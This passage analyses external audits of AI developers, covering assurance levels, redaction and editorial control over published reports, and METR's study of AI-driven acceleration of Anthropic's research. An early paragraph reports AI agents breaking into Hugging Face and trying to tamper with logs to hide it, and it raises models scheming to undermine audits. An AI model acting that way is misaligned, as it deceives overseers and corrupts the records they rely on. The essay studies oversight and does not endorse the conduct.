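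Embedded auditors are a simpler way to monitor a company, and some companies have begun to admit them. But even METR's access at Anthropic has exclusions, while AAL-3 would give auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision. Expecting AAL-3 in early 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

Auditors may also have to deal with deception by the AI itself. Brundage and colleagues expected at least a few months to pass before models could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. In July 2026 the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs. They failed to hide what they had done, but an auditor can no longer assume that a company's records are accurate just because its staff are honest.

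The lower levels are still useful. An AAL-2 audit can find a neglected safeguard or a badly designed survey, and most companies probably make mistakes more often than they carry out elaborate deceptions. But if a government suspected a developer of hiding a dangerous model, even excellent auditors could not settle the question with an AAL-2 audit. For now, the government would have to rely on whistleblowers, its own investigators and any legal powers it had to demand records.

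## Publication, redaction and what outsiders can check

Most people will see only an audit's published report, whatever level of assurance the audit reaches. The developer often helps decide what that report contains.

### Correction, redaction and editorial control

In a factual correction, the developer points out an error and the assessor decides whether to change the text. In a redaction, the developer has information removed before publication. Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes, how it is worded or whether it is published.

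Correction, redaction and editorial control can turn into one another. Suppose a draft report on the invented mail assistant states that 21 attacks succeeded through spreadsheet comments, and that engineers had known about the fault since March. The developer shows that the engineers learned of it in May, and the assessor corrects the date. The developer then asks the assessor to leave out the text of the successful attacks until it has repaired the fault, which is a reasonable redaction. Finally, the developer has the statement about the engineers removed because internal discussions are confidential. This is also a redaction, but readers will now think that the developer overlooked the fault, when it had ignored it. Because the removal changes the report's conclusion about the developer, it is editorial control.

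According to Reuters, as relayed by the news site RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. But changes to tone and emphasis go beyond correction or redaction, and they affect what a hurried reader remembers.

A developer can also leave evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

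### The autumn negotiations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence." *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

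Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a different account. Anthropic said that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports gives it editorial control even if it never rejects one, because those evaluators know it could.

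The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer might protect secrets, but staff would probably speak less freely in front of one. The ban would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

METR published its own approach on 14 October. Under this approach, METR can disclose whether a developer has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. NDTV quotes METR's promise that its report would openly describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work." Anthropic announced its three tiers of access on 15 October.

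### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November was an early test of this approach. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because AI that greatly accelerates its own development could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them.

Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for future models, and let it interview staff. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

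The estimate also depends on how the analyst handles the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR's overall conclusion was a judgement based on all the evidence. Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and that the team still disagreed.

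METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called the split between AI and other causes substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled, AI supplied 0.8 of the added speed, and Anthropic would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

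The study's most striking number came from informal Slack polls, in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave this estimate little weight because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

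METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

METR listed errors that could push its estimate either way. The acceleration may look larger than it is, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact has grown.

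### What readers could verify

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

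The main conclusions differ in how far an outsider can check them.

| METR's conclusion | What an outsider can use | What the outsider cannot inspect in full |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are growing 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models | The unreleased models |
| Training compute is not the cause | METR's stated confidence | Anthropic's compute data |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Poll results and METR's caveats | Interviews and internal data |
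| No major bottleneck is in sight | METR's stated doubts | The analysis of bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration | The public report and some quotations from the private one | The rest of the private report |

The first conclusion is the easiest to check. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can run the same benchmarks, though a released version may differ from the version METR saw.

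The finding on bottlenecks is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders will learn something if progress stalls within a year, but too late for anyone who needs to decide now how to prepare.

The last row of the table shows how much a published summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading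 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but most readers would not have guessed a figure of 1.97 from "not yet". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report could not have made that criticism as precisely.

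### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

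A company that wants the industry to slow down has a good reason not to publish a method for speeding up, but that reason justifies hiding methods more than hiding results. METR might, for instance, have been able to say how many of the redacted measures pointed to an acceleration above 1.5 without naming any of them. Perhaps even that would have revealed too much, but outsiders can't judge without seeing the redacted material.

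Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in what investors and competitors learned. Because of that interest, someone other than Anthropic should ideally have checked whether its stated reason applied to each redaction, though the interest doesn't show that the reason was false.

The study is little guide to how the terms announced in October will work. McCandlish said it was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public from the study, whereas it has promised METR's embedded team that it will redact only narrow categories of information.

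### Two reports with different weaknesses

METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave readers more evidence but a weaker guarantee. Readers could see for themselves from its three estimates of the model's time horizon that the measurement was unreliable.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For example, if the benchmark scores OpenAI shared had led METR to think the model was far ahead of others, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

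Readers of the November study know that METR could publish its main conclusions, whatever they were. The missing evidence still matters, but blocking a conclusion does more harm because the public may never learn that the conclusion existed.

Developers do not always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, says that the four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but "had no editorial control." The subject probably made disclosure easier, because evidence that an AI agent disobeyed instructions is embarrassing but less useful to a competitor than the reasons one company's research has sped up.

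### Whether a redacted report can be credible

A defender of the November report could argue that readers can rely on METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence, because METR saw it, stated its conclusions freely and told readers about the redactions. People rely on auditors of company accounts in much the same way.

METR saw a great deal and described its access as unprecedented. But Anthropic supplied the data, and METR's changing view of the bottlenecks suggests that it might have changed its mind again with another month. Seeing the redacted material was also less decisive because, as METR acknowledges, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

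METR could publish its main conclusions, including criticism of Anthropic, but KSL reports that the redactions restricted how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. A government deciding whether to act might need those details, since an acceleration of 1.3 would call for very different preparations than one of 3.

Disclosing the redactions shows readers where evidence is missing, but not whether that evidence is convincing.

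The defence therefore depends on trust in METR's judgement. Suppose a reader initially put the chance of a substantial acceleration at 20 per cent. If METR gets such questions right four times in five, whichever answer is true, a finding of substantial acceleration should by itself raise the reader's estimate to 50 per cent. If METR gets them right three times in five, the estimate should rise to only 27 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, because later events have tested few of METR's public judgements of this kind.

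Readers have some reasons to trust the report. METR took no fee and published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the team wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. However, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. The report is credible enough to justify closer attention to the pace of AI research, but an outsider would struggle to use it to defend a precise figure. METR itself thinks the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

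### Ways to widen the checking

A confidential report to a regulator would let someone outside the developer and the assessor read the full text. The regulator could tell the public whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusions. The regulator would need technical staff and good security, and the public would have to trust it as well as the assessor. Giving the full report to the developer's board is easier to arrange, and the board can delay a release. But the directors have duties to the company, so their approval would reassure outsiders less.

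An independent redaction reviewer would have a narrower job. An investor writing in Financial Express suggests that a reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when publication might cause harm. The public version would still record the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for the redactions and any material disagreement. For the November study, such a reviewer could have tested Anthropic's claim that each redacted item would help competitors. This would probably have been the most direct remedy, although confirming that a redaction is justified does not verify the conclusion behind it.

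A second assessor could check the conclusion. If two assessors were each right four times in five and made their errors independently, their agreement would raise the reader's estimate from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. But evaluators often share training, methods and assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The developer would also have to reveal its secrets to another team. A second assessment seems most worthwhile when the evidence is as ambiguous as it was here.

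Publishing disagreements has far fewer drawbacks. METR could publish each team member's estimate of the acceleration, perhaps anonymously, so that readers could see whether one person or half the team favoured a figure near 1.3. Developers can also reply in public. McCandlish said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its research. That would help outsiders see where the two interpretations differ, as long as Anthropic describes any of the same redacted evidence it relies on.

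Reporting standards can make omissions easier to notice by giving readers a list of items to look for. Two examples are STREAM, which covers how developers' model reports describe evaluations, and AEF-1, which covers the assessor's independence and access. Such a standard could require a report to name each important piece of evidence that readers can't see, whether it was redacted or never included, though it can't make a developer reveal a trade secret. Under that requirement, Anthropic's February report would have had to list the internal tests and survey answers that it only summarised, even though it contained no redactions for METR to review.
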